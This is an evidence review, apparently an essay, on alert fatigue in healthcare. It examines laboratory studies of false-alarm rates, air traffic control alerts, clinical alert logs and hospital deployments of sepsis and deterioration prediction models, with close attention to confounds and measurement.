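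Nearly doubling the time per check made little difference, but adding another task brought the cry-wolf effect back at a PPV of 10%. At a PPV of 30%, checking was still the most common response among students with the extra task. It took both a low PPV and the extra task to make most students ignore the alarm. If nurses behave the same way, they could respond well to a sepsis alert on a quiet ward and poorly to the same alert on a busy ward, even if it is equally accurate on both. A nurse's check also takes far longer than 14 seconds and often doesn't settle the diagnosis, so workload could have a greater effect in a hospital.

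Ignoring alarms can also have benefits. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, student pilots complied less as alerts became less accurate, but they did better on their other task. On a ward, the equivalent task might be looking after a sicker patient.

A hospital could try to avoid these problems by raising the threshold, but the system would then miss more cases, and misses also change behavior. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* compared alarms that were 90% and 60% reliable in a flight simulation with 88 participants. Lower reliability changed how people responded to alarms only if the errors were mostly false alarms. If the errors were mostly misses, it changed how much people relied on silence to mean that nothing was wrong. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, students never checked containers that the system had passed when 98% of those containers were good.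 When 93% were good, they checked about 40% of them. A few missed cases of sepsis might lead nurses to watch unflagged patients more closely, which would be safer but would take up some of the time that the higher threshold saved.

### Air traffic controllers

The best-known evidence against the idea that false alerts make people indifferent comes from professionals at work. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records for 497 alerts at five American facilities. Each alert warned a controller that two aircraft might come too close together. Overall, 47% were false. Wickens and colleagues did not find that controllers at the facilities with the most false alerts responded more slowly to true ones or ignored them more often. Those facilities also did not have more cases of aircraft coming too close together.

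This result only weakly contradicts the laboratory experiments. A false alert rate of 47% means a PPV of 53%, well above the 25% at which Getty and colleagues saw responses slow down. Controllers also watch the aircraft on radar, so they didn't depend on the alert to discover the danger and could judge immediately whether it was true. They often changed a plane's course before the alert appeared. Such early action can make a sound warning look false afterwards, a problem that Meyer and Bitan described in operators who prevent failures. Five facilities are also a small sample for detecting a relationship between false alerts and response.

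Other studies of air traffic control appear to show much worse response to alerts. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a 2007 report for the Federal Aviation Administration, found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, many of which were very brief. Wickens and colleagues asked whether controllers neglected true alerts, so the two findings don't conflict. If most alerts are false, a controller who ignores only the false ones will have a low response rate without showing a cry-wolf effect. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at en-route facilities were a nuisance. They based this estimate partly on whether controllers had responded, so it isn't independent evidence that false alerts cause controllers to respond less.

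Some conflict alerts are far less accurate than those in the American study. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts judged 313 of 315 alerts in West African airspace to be false, a PPV of less than 1%. Sepsis alerts have PPVs between those of the two systems. The steady response of American controllers at a PPV of 53% is weak evidence about how nurses would respond at 4% or 14.5%.

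### From students to nurses

Manzey and colleagues assigned PPVs at random, so their experiments can show that a lower PPV causes people to respond differently. Hospital records rarely allow that conclusion, because a ward with a less accurate alert may also have sicker patients or fewer staff.

Laboratory experiments with clinicians are scarce. Only two of the 32 publications in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* used a laboratory design, and their participants were nonclinicians such as university students. The experiments with clinicians have mostly tested equipment. In *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* (2018), 16 registered nurses in a simulated 20-bed unit received 60 alarms and alerts over three hours. Only 10% were important. Nurses responded sooner to patients in trouble when they wore a device that helped them sort the signals. But the share of important signals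 was the same with and without the device, so the experiment can't show whether a higher PPV would have improved their response. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (2018) used patient mannequins to compare two monitor settings, and it did not test PPV directly either.

Nurses differ from the students in ways that could make them respond more or less often. A nurse's mistake can kill a patient rather than lose two points, which should make nurses more cautious. Nurses also have information about the patient that the software lacks, so they may be able to pick out the true alerts and ignore the rest with little harm. But Manzey and colleagues told students exactly how accurate the alarm was, while a nurse has to infer it from scattered cases and may never learn whether a particular patient had sepsis.

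The experiments were also too short to show what months of exposure do. Students in the first two experiments completed two blocks of 100 decisions, and in the first experiment each block took about 13 minutes. Students whose task didn't let them check became more extreme in the second block, ignoring more alarms at low PPVs, while students who could check ignored fewer.

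## Alert logs: does response fall with time or with volume?

The laboratory sessions lasted a few hours at most, whereas a nurse may work with the same alert for years. Clinical software logs every alert it displays and every click that follows, so researchers can track responses over long periods. In these logs, response falls more consistently with the number of alerts than with the time since launch, but the studies tested the effect of time only weakly. Most of the alerts came from simple rules, such as a reminder that a vaccine is due, rather than from predictive models.

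### Thirty-six weeks of a trial-recruitment alert

The main evidence for a decline over time comes from an alert that helps recruit patients for clinical trials. When a patient's record meets a trial's criteria, such an alert prompts the physician to consider whether the patient is eligible and makes it easy to message the trial's coordinator (*Effect of a clinical trial alert system on physician participation*). In *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, Embi and Leonard (2012) followed 178 physicians who received one for 36 weeks. The response rate fell by 2.7% with each time period but was still between 30% and 40% at the end.

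Later accounts disagree on how long each period was. Ancker and colleagues report a decline of 2.7% a week, while Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations* and Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* report 2.7% every two weeks. All three put the starting rate at about 50%. Embi and Leonard used a Poisson regression, which estimates proportional changes, so each period's rate should be about 97.3% of the one before. The rate would then fall to about 31% after 18 two-week periods, or about 19% after 36 one-week periods. Only the two-week reading fits a final rate of 30–40%.

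Overload and desensitization are doubtful explanations for this decline, because the physicians rarely saw the alert. Fierce Healthcare reports 907 alerts, which is about five per physician, or one every seven weeks. Discounting seems more likely, because a physician who has read the alert once or twice already knows about the trial and may have decided that it doesn't suit most patients. Health Data Management reports that the response rate eventually leveled off, as expected once physicians had learned how useful the alert was.

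Referrals to the trial fell from about 33% to 9%, much faster than responses. If both rates are per alert, then at the start physicians referred about two-thirds of the patients whose alerts they answered, and by the end a quarter. They may have lost interest in the trial, or they may have already referred their most suitable patients. In the second case, the later alerts were less useful and it was reasonable to ignore more of them.

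### Reminders in New York clinics

Ancker and colleagues studied many alerts at once, using logs from 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centers in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, on topics such as vaccines, cancer screening and diabetes tests. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 a year and accepted 19% of them.

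Clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, which were reminders the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. These differences are proportional, so if one group of clinicians accepted 20% of reminders, a group receiving one more per visit would be expected to accept 14%, and a group receiving two more about 10%.

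The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference. A yearly total is a poor measure of how busy a clinician was when an alert appeared, so this result may not conflict with the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, in which an additional task led students to ignore more alarms.

The effect of additional reminders suggests overload, but the effect of repeats fits discounting at least as well as overload, because a clinician who has dismissed a reminder learns little from seeing it again for the same patient. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the first reminder, compared with 52% when they had accepted it.

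But these results compare different clinicians, and a low acceptance rate can itself lead to more reminders. Suppose two clinicians each have 100 patients who need a vaccine and see every patient three times in a year. A reminder appears at each visit until the clinician accepts it.

| | Accepts half of reminders | Accepts one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders at first visits | 100 | 100 |
| Reminders at second visits | 50 | 90 |
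| Reminders at third visits | 25 | 81 |
| Total | 175 | 271 |
| Share that are repeats | 43% | 63% |

The second clinician's low acceptance rate causes the extra reminders and repeats, rather than resulting from them. Real reminders sometimes reappear even after a clinician accepts them, so this effect probably explains only part of the association.

A stronger test would change the number of alerts and watch how the same people respond. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after their hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts. This drop could have happened without any change in the pharmacists' behavior, so it doesn't show that having fewer alerts relieved overload. If pharmacists override 930 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital retires 500 that they always overrode, they will override 430 of the remaining 500, which is 86%.

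In *Public health communications and alert fatigue*, which studied messages sent outside patient records, each additional message per week lowered clinicians' odds of recalling what a message was about by 41%. But van der Sijs and colleagues found no relationship between the number of drug alerts and the override rate across the studies they reviewed.

### How much the New York test of time could detect

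Ancker and colleagues also looked for desensitization to six reminders that the network launched during the study. Each was in use for at least six months, and at least ten clinicians received it five or more times. The researchers plotted monthly acceptance rates for 46 clinicians, expecting an early peak and then a decline.

Only one reminder, for flu vaccines in patients over 65, showed that pattern. Ancker and colleagues think acceptance dropped because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. Acceptance of two other reminders rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern. The researchers concluded that the data did not support desensitization.

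The test could easily have missed a decline as large as the one Embi and Leonard found. A fall of 2.7% every two weeks is about 6% a month, which would reduce an acceptance rate of 20% to 14% in six months. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 600 alerts at the start and 600 at the end, and more if each clinician contributed many alerts. A reminder that barely qualified for the New York analysis might have had only 50 alerts in total and about ten acceptances.

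The published slopes are also imprecise. They ranged from +0.16 to −0.34, or from a 17% rise to a 29% fall per month if the models measured time in months. On that scale, the decline Embi and Leonard reported would be a slope of about −0.06, well within the range. None of the six P values was below 0.03, so the 95% margin of error must have been at least 0.14 for the steepest rise and 0.31 for the steepest fall. Neither estimate was precise enough to distinguish a slope of −0.06 from no change.

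The clinicians' network had also used the same records software since 2003, and they were already receiving thousands of reminders a year. If reminders in general had made them less responsive, this could have happened long before the six new ones appeared. The median acceptance rate for all reminders changed little during the study, from 18.6% in 2010 to 19.6% in 2011, 20.9% in 2012 and 18.6% in the first half of 2013.

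When staff turn over, yearly averages like these can hide a decline in each clinician's response. Suppose every clinician accepts 30% of reminders in the first year on the job, 20% in the second and 10% in the third, and then leaves. A clinic with equal numbers of first-, second- and third-year clinicians would average 20% every year, even though each clinician's rate was falling. The number of clinicians in the New York data rose from 55 in 2010 to 87 in 2013, so at least 32 of those in the 2013 figures were not in the 2010 figures.

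### A depression alert with growing competition

Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses*, followed a single alert at UCLA Health while the number of other alerts grew. The alert appeared in a physician's view of the chart, without blocking the screen, when a patient's questionnaire answers suggested at least mild depression. Physicians counted as responding if they added a diagnosis, opened further guidance, or recorded a step such as starting treatment or making a referral. The logs covered 55,649 visits to 418 physicians between September 2017 and February 2021.

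The monthly response rate stayed between 50% and 60% until early 2019. In June 2019 the average number of other alerts during the same visit doubled, from 0.6 to 1.2. The response rate then fell gradually over many months.

The long steady period suggests that physicians did not become desensitized to the depression alert itself, although the evidence is limited. The median physician saw the alert only 72 times in three and a half years. The number of visits with an alert also rose steadily until January 2019, so physicians who were new to it may have kept the average up.

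Murad and colleagues then counted all the reminders, except drug alerts, that each physician had seen in the 90 days before a visit. They adjusted the response rates for physician and patient characteristics.

| Alerts in the previous 90 days | Adjusted response rate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 39% | 1 (reference) |
| 125–333 | 42% | 1.12 |
| 334–720 | 32% | 0.71 |
| More than 720 | 20% | 0.38 |

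The odds ratio of 0.38 corresponds to a halving of the response rate, from 39% to 20%. Competing alerts during the same visit had a smaller effect. The response rate was 35% with none and 30% with three or more, and the effect was clear only among physicians in the middle two groups.

None of the three explanations fits the 90-day effect neatly. Overload should depend on a physician's current workload, not on last month's alerts, so it would explain the effect only if physicians with a high 90-day count also have the most to do now. Desensitization, strictly defined, requires repeated exposure to the same alert, but most of the alerts in the 90-day count were different ones. Discounting, however, might spread from one alert to another, because a physician who has dismissed hundreds of irrelevant reminders may stop expecting any reminder to be useful. This would take time, which could explain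 why response fell gradually after the number of alerts jumped.

Comparing physicians' responses before and after a long leave could help separate these explanations. If they were desensitized before they left, their response rate should be higher when they return. If they had learned that reminders were useless, it would probably still be low. If they were overloaded, it should depend on how many alerts they face after they return.

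Physicians who see many alerts may also differ from those who see few. For example, the adjusted response rate was 8% among psychiatrists and 35% among internists. Murad and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, comparing each physician's visits with that physician's other visits, and the results barely changed. This is the best evidence in these logs that alert volume itself affects response.

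This evidence is still not conclusive, because the model did not adjust for the date. The number of alerts rose after June 2019, so a physician's visits with high 90-day alert counts would mostly have come late in the study. Anything else that lowered response in those months would look like an effect of volume. UCLA upgraded its records system in November 2019, and California's pandemic shutdown began in March 2020. The decline began before either event, but either could have deepened it.

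### Nurses and bedside alarms

Bedside monitor alarms are far more frequent than reminders, so they are a more extreme test of the effect of volume. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital. They timed how long a nurse took to enter the room or look in through a window after an alarm sounded with no clinician present. An alarm counted as actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. Only 12.9% of alarms in intensive care and 1.0% on the general ward were actionable.

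Nurses responded more slowly when the same patient had recently had many nonactionable alarms. The times below are estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

On the ward, the slowdown affected only some alarms. Nurses' observed median response time was similar in the group with the fewest recent alarms (9.8 minutes) and the group with the most (8.3 minutes), but the slowest quarter of responses took at least 18 minutes in the first group and at least 58 minutes in the second. A hospital that tracked only the median would have missed these long delays. The second group contained just 58 alarms, however, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

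Two hours is too short to show the effect of months of exposure. The results could reflect overload, or nurses discounting one patient's alarms, since a nurse who has found a loose sensor several times will expect to find it again. The study was too small to adjust for differences between nurses or patients. Some monitors may have alarmed often because the child was well enough to move around, which would justify a slower response. In a study covered by Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019), nurses did not respond to 67% of alarms, often because they saw no need for further assessment or treatment.

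*Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms*, by Bonafide, Localio and colleagues, later analyzed more than 500 hours of video of 38 nurses. Response time rose by 15% with each hour of a nurse's shift, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. At that rate, it would double in five hours. Ordinary tiredness could explain this increase just as well as repeated alarms could.

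Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that nurses with less than a year's experience were among the fastest to respond, as were those who had already answered an alarm that required intervention. Discounting would explain the faster response after a useful alarm, but such an alarm is also a sign that the patient is unstable. Experienced nurses' slower response could reflect desensitization or discounting over years, and Bonafide and colleagues suggest that long-term exposure may matter more than short-term exposure. But they compared new nurses with experienced ones rather than following the same nurses over time, and experienced nurses may be better at judging which alarms can wait.

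The share of intensive care alarms that were actionable was similar to the PPV of some sepsis alerts, such as the 14.5% per patient at Tufts, but the alarms were far more frequent. No nurse receives 80 sepsis alerts about one patient in two hours, so the delays in answering these alarms don't indicate how quickly nurses would answer a sepsis alert.

### Fast clicks and changing denominators

A click in a log does not show whether the clinician read the alert. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias et al., 2019) measured how long 1.2 million pop-ups stayed open at Duke University Health System. Physicians and other prescribers closed 67% of inpatient alerts and 39% of outpatient alerts in under three seconds. Three seconds is long enough to read about a dozen words or to recognize a familiar alert by its layout. Elias and colleagues think many of the closures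 in under two seconds were habitual, but they could not rule out that users had understood the alerts and made a decision.

Duke also introduced a new outpatient alert during the study, for patients with uncontrolled blood pressure. Users had to acknowledge the reading and choose or type an explanation of what they planned to do. The median time on the alert was ten seconds in the first two months, then fell to six seconds in the third month and stayed there. Steady desensitization would probably have continued past the third month, so learning is a better explanation. Users may have concluded that the alert didn't deserve much thought, or just become quicker at filling in the form.

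Pop-ups probably took too little time to overload most users at Duke. The median user saw 12 a month, and the median monthly time was 49 seconds for inpatient alerts and 28 seconds for outpatient alerts. But the busiest 5% of users saw 41% of all alerts, averaging 169 a month each, and spent about 13 minutes a month on them. An average response rate for the whole system would therefore depend heavily on this small group.

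Changes to an alert can also alter its response rate without changing what clinicians do for patients. In *A Closer Look at the "Right" Format for Clinical Decision Support*, one alert appeared more than three times as often each week after a redesign. Users clicked its link 0.67 times per patient both before and after, but the click rate per alert fell from about 55% to 14%. Without the per-patient figure, that drop would look like severe fatigue. Ancker and colleagues measured acceptance per reminder, so some of their volume effect could have the same cause. Murad and colleagues counted one response per visit, which makes their result less vulnerable to this problem.

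Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined a measure of alert fatigue. That review used the number of alerts as a proxy, which assumes the link between volume and response that researchers are trying to test. Ray and colleagues propose measuring a sustained fall in *appropriate* responses from an established baseline, after controlling for other influences. This measure would not count a justified override as fatigue, but it would require someone to judge which responses were appropriate, which none of the log studies above did. It would also miss a hospital where staff ignored the alerts from the first day, because their responses would show no fall from baseline.

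Sepsis alerts also differ from reminders in ways that could change how response develops. When a vaccine reminder appears, the record usually does lack the vaccine, and a clinician can often deal with the reminder in seconds, whereas most sepsis alerts are false and take longer to check. Direct evidence has to come from predictive alerts, including monthly response rates from hospitals that use sepsis models and research at Johns Hopkins on the effect of recent alerts.

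## Response rates in hospitals that deployed sepsis and deterioration models

Hospitals have reported very different responses to predictive alerts. Nurses at Duke ignored most alerts from an early warning score, and the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. At UC San Diego, response held steady for five months, and at Ochsner Health in Louisiana it may have risen. Kaiser Permanente has nurses at another site screen each alert before ward staff receive it. The hospitals differed in how accurate their systems were, how many alerts they sent and to whom, and what they counted as a response. Their reports are therefore better evidence of which arrangements accompanied good response than of whether response declines over time.

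### Duke's early warning score

In 2015 Duke University Health System added NEWS to its electronic records and began alerting ward nurses whenever a patient's score crossed the threshold. *Minimal Impact of Implemented Early Warning Score and Best Practice Alert* (Bedoya, Clement and colleagues, 2019) compared 42,402 patients from a year before the launch with 42,920 from a year after it, at an academic hospital and a community hospital. The hazard of death or transfer to intensive care was 6% lower after the launch at the first hospital and 10% lower at the second, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that nurses had generally ignored the alerts. *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 research protocol from the same health system, reports that 86% of the alerts were ignored.

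Only 7.4% of alerts at the community hospital and 2.2% at the academic one were correct, meaning that the patient died or went to intensive care within 12 hours. If nurses responded to the other 14% of alerts, they responded more often than the alerts were correct, so they dismissed fewer alerts than probability matching would predict. The software sent 175,357 alerts, or about four per patient if all of them came after the launch.

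In discussion groups, nurses said they didn't understand how the score worked or how to use it. They also said that alerts they had not accepted kept firing for the same patient, which makes the 86% hard to interpret. A nurse who dismissed six alerts about a patient and answered the seventh would have ignored 86% of them but still assessed the patient. The figure also covers a whole year, so it doesn't show whether nurses ignored the alerts from the first week or gradually stopped responding to them.

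### What Duke tried next

After the evaluation, the academic hospital replaced NEWS with a model trained on its own patients. The community hospital, where the alerts had been more accurate, kept NEWS.

*Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of an In-Hospital Optimized Early Warning Score* (O'Brien, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) describes the design of the replacement. The team asked nurses how they wanted to use an alert and learned that percentages made the nurses uncomfortable, because even a high-risk patient could have less than a 1% chance of deteriorating in the next 12 hours. The team therefore sorted patients into red, yellow and green groups. They set the red threshold to give a PPV of 10%, and the yellow threshold so that red and yellow together would include 80% of deteriorations.

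The model then ran in silent mode for ten weeks.

| | PPV | Share of deteriorations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| NEWS alert | 1.9% | 24% |
| Red | 10.8% | 5% |
| Yellow | 1.7% | 28% |

Red flags were far more accurate than NEWS alerts but very rare. The published percentages correspond to four correct red flags out of 37, so the true PPV could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 25%. Red and yellow flags together caught 33% of deteriorations, well short of the planned 80%, and O'Brien and colleagues concluded that the yellow threshold needed to be lowered. Yellow flags were already no more accurate than NEWS alerts, and a lower threshold would probably make them less accurate.

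Whether nurses are better off with only the red flags depends on how often they respond. Suppose they answer 14% of NEWS alerts, whether true or false. NEWS catches 24% of deteriorations, so its system sensitivity is 14% of 24%, or 3.3%. Red flags catch 5%, so they would help more patients than NEWS only if nurses answered more than about two-thirds of the red flags. Nurses might well do so, because red flags are rare and right one time in ten.

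Duke's replacement for NEWS is mainly for charge nurses, who oversee the other nurses on a ward, and it appears around the shift changes at 8 AM and 8 PM, whereas NEWS interrupts ward nurses at any hour. If response improved, the cause could be the timing, the colors, the change in who receives the score or the better accuracy. Comparing the two hospitals would not show which, because they also differ in size and in how they govern such tools.

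The 2026 protocol describes three online workshops held to learn from staff why they had not taken up these scores. Ten people who worked with NEWS or its replacement attended the first. The facilitator began by showing them a graph with two lines, one for the high, steady commitment that planners had hoped for and the other for a commitment that declined over time, and asked whether it matched their experience. In the second workshop, staff drew their own graphs of how influences on use, such as data quality, changed over time.

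The researchers sketched the falling line to start the discussion and did not plot it from alert logs, so it does not measure a decline. If the staff agreed with it, that would be evidence that they remembered losing interest, though showing them the line may also have led them to remember it that way. The team is now turning the workshops' diagrams into a simulation, which can show what would follow if the staff's account is right but can't confirm that account.

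According to an April 2026 update from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, Duke's newest system has used a machine-learning model since May 2025 to score patients on the academic hospital's stepdown units every 20 minutes. These units care for patients too sick for an ordinary ward. When a patient's risk is high, the software first pages the charge nurse of the hospital's patient response team, not the ward nurses. By mid-April, it had sent 3,966 pages about 1,437 hospital stays.

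The institute reports 8.7 pages a day, but the total since launch averages about 12 a day, so the volume may have fallen after two changes that the response team's nurses helped to make. The developers lengthened the pause after each page from four hours to six and stopped sending pages about patients on comfort care. At Duke Raleigh Hospital, which joined in January 2026, lead nurses are comparing the number of pages with the number of notes that nurses write afterwards. A note is better evidence of a response than a click because the nurse writes it after reviewing the chart and visiting the patient. At a third hospital, Duke plans to set the thresholds partly by how many patients the nurses have time to assess.

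### Michigan during the first wave of COVID-19

The University of Michigan paused alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many of them. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked whether alert volume had risen. They took the model's scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems and counted the alerts that a threshold of 6 would produce, with at most one per patient per day.

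| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert each day | 9% | 21% |

Daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, and two weeks later there were 1,504 alerts a day. The hospitals had canceled elective surgery, which raised the share of patients with an alert because fewer healthier patients were admitted. But the cancellations can't explain the rise in total alerts, which must have come from patients who were sicker or who had another illness that the model flagged as sepsis. At these rates, a nurse with five patients would have gone from one alert every two days to one a day.

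Overload is the natural explanation for the nurses' complaints, because the number of alerts jumped within weeks while the software stayed the same. Discounting could have contributed too. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, but they note that hospitals had designed their responses to these alerts for bacterial sepsis. Even an accurate alert may have been little help to a nurse deciding what to do for a patient with COVID-19.

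Michigan's experience also doesn't show that response rates fell. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that nurses had described the level of alerts as untenable, but that the study did not quantify alert fatigue. The nurses may have complained because they were still answering every alert.

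Pauses like this one can bias the wider evidence. When a hospital switches off an alert that its staff can't keep up with, its record of responses ends when response rates are likely at their lowest. The longest records therefore tend to come from hospitals where staff found the alerts tolerable.

### Five steady months at UC San Diego

The best evidence of steady response comes from COMPOSER, the model that UC San Diego introduced in two emergency departments in December 2022. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* that nurses received an average of 235 alerts a month through April 2023. They closed only 5.9% of the alerts without acknowledging them. In about 55% of cases they chose the reply "Will Notify MD Immediately". Other options let them say that they suspected no infection or that treatment was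 already under way. The mix of replies stayed consistent over the five months.

With 235 alerts a month, random variation could hide a change of up to about eight percentage points over the period. If the share of "will notify" replies had fallen as fast as the response rate did in Embi and Leonard's study of trial-recruitment alerts, it would have dropped from 55% to about 43%, and the hospital would probably have noticed. The hospital could have missed a decline half as fast.

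However, the nurses had little opportunity to become desensitized, because each received an average of 1.65 alerts a month, or about eight in the whole period. Students in the experiments by Manzey and colleagues faced more alarms than that within minutes. The physicians in Embi and Leonard's study responded less after a similarly small number of alerts, but all of those alerts were about a single trial, whereas each sepsis alert was about a new patient.

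A nurse's reply to an alert records only what the nurse intends to do. Boussina and colleagues found that patients received antibiotics sooner when the nurse had replied that they would notify a doctor. In their example of an 80-year-old man with several other illnesses, the expected time from triage to antibiotics was 7.7 hours with that reply and 14.5 hours with "No Infection Suspected." This difference suggests that nurses were judging the patients and not just clicking the first reply on the list. It doesn't measure the effect of notifying a doctor, because the patients nurses worried about probably looked sicker and would have received antibiotics sooner anyway.

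Several design choices could have kept response high. The developers sent the alerts to nurses because nurses open charts often, while an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients and would see a pop-up only after opening the right chart. When a patient's data differ too much from its training data, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" instead of making a prediction, which the developers had earlier found cut false alarms by 75%. Gabriel Wardi, one of the developers, describes two more decisions in *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?*. The team ran the model silently for nine months and reviewed cases where it had misfired. They also chose not to focus on patients whose sepsis was obvious on arrival, which would have spared nurses many accurate but useless alerts.

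Boussina and colleagues call for longer follow-up because a sudden launch can temporarily raise awareness and people are prone to fatigue and complacency. The hospital has since moved to COMPOSER-LLM, which uses a language model to check borderline scores. Its developers report in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* that it was about as accurate on live patients as on past records, even though a live patient's notes may be incomplete. Greater accuracy should make nurses less likely to discount alerts, but an accuracy test doesn't show whether they responded differently.

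### A rising share at Ochsner

Ochsner Health used Epic's sepsis model but designed its own alerts. The software sorted ward patients into four risk levels and interrupted staff only for the top two. Doctors saw the alert when they entered an order or a note. They could decline it by giving a reason, and if they answered that the patient did not have sepsis or was already receiving adequate treatment, the alert was silenced for 24 hours. Nurses answered three questions, about possible infection, vital signs and other symptoms, and organ dysfunction. If they answered yes to all three, a protocol let them order a lactate test without waiting for a doctor. Any no silenced the alert for a day.

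*Alert to Action* (Fixler, Oliaro and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of alerts followed by a logged action rose from 8.7% in March 2022 to 12.2% in September, while the number of alerts per inpatient day fell. Less alert overload could explain the rise, but the paper does not make clear which alerts the figures cover. Its abstract gives almost the same range, 8.4% to 12.1%, as the average for all of Ochsner's pop-up alerts, not just those for sepsis, so the rise may have little to do with sepsis.

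Even if the figures are for sepsis alerts, the rate could have risen without any change in staff behavior. Only five of the 14 hospitals had the alerts running on their wards when the study began, so the September average includes nine that joined partway through. The team also revised the alerts every week in response to feedback. Removing alerts that staff ignored would raise the rate by itself, as it could have for the pharmacists whose hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts.

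Fixler and colleagues also report counts for the nurses' sepsis screenings separately. Nurses started the treatment protocol for 39 patients in six months, and the response rate depends on which group of patients is the denominator.

| Compared with | Number | Share for whom nurses started the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| All screenings | 1,959 | 2% |
| Screenings with three yes answers | 237 | 16% |
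| Screenings with three yes answers, excluding patients already receiving appropriate care | 55 | 71% |

The paper compares the 16% with the average for all pop-ups and concludes that staff engaged more with the sepsis alert. That comparison favors the sepsis alert, because the 16% excludes every patient for whom a nurse answered no. The 71% is more informative. When a nurse confirmed the suspicion and nobody had yet acted on it, treatment usually followed. But there were few such patients, because 182 of the 237 (77%) were already receiving appropriate care, about the same share as in the 2021 Michigan study.

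Completed screenings rose from an average of 16.5 a week in March to 164 a week in August, a much faster increase than that in the rate of action. Fixler and colleagues attribute the rise partly to the new hospitals, which included two large academic centers, and suggest that growing familiarity and better design also helped. They did not report the trend separately for the five original hospitals, so readers cannot tell how much familiarity and design contributed.

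### Remote nurses at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente Northern California did the most to protect ward staff from alerts. Its Advance Alert Monitor model calculates each ward patient's risk of dying or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care in the next 12 hours. In a pilot at two hospitals that began in 2013, clinicians could see the scores on a dashboard that refreshed every six hours. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) explains that Kaiser switched to hourly scores for the other 19 hospitals and hid them from hospital staff to limit alert fatigue.

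When a patient's risk reaches 8%, the alert goes to a specially trained nurse working remotely, who reviews the chart and contacts the hospital's rapid response nurse. The rapid response nurse assesses the patient and calls the physician, who may start a rescue protocol, arrange urgent palliative care, or both. Rapid response nurses are on duty around the clock and have no regular patients. The remote nurse keeps following the case and checks that the hospital meets the program's standards, so someone notices if an alert goes unanswered.

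At this threshold, the model produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients, or about ten a day in a hospital with 350 ward patients. It catches only 49% of deteriorations, which Kaiser accepted to keep the number of alerts low enough for a small team to handle.

Escobar and colleagues found that, among patients who reached the threshold, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower at hospitals running the program than at hospitals still waiting for it. The health system randomized only the order of the first three hospitals, so differences between sites could account for some of the gap. If the program did save lives, staff must have acted on a good share of the alerts, but mortality data don't measure that share or whether it changed during the two-and-a-half-year rollout. They also don't separate the effect of the alert from that of the staffing, and Kaiser Permanente (2020) itself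 credits the results to workflow and teamwork as well as to the software.

Ward nurses may not welcome alerts even after remote screening. *Nursing implications of an early warning system implemented to reduce adverse events* reports interviews at another hospital, where a virtual team of critical care nurses monitored the alerts. A year after the launch, nurses there still raised concerns about inaccuracy, poor timing and interruptions to their work.

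### Differences that could explain the results

| System | Who gets the alert first | Volume | Measure | Result | Follow-up | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke, NEWS | Ward nurses | About 4 per patient | Alerts not ignored | 14% | 12 months | One figure only |
| Michigan, Epic version 1 | Nurses | About 1 a day per 5 patients in April 2020 (24-hospital average) | Nurses' complaints | Alerts paused | 3–4 weeks of the pandemic | Complaints grew |
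| UC San Diego, COMPOSER | Emergency nurses | 1.65 per nurse per month | Acknowledged; promised to notify a doctor | 94%; 55% | 5 months | Steady |
| Ochsner, Epic model | Ward nurses and doctors | Falling | Any logged action | 8.7% to 12.2%, possibly for all pop-ups | 6 months | Rising |
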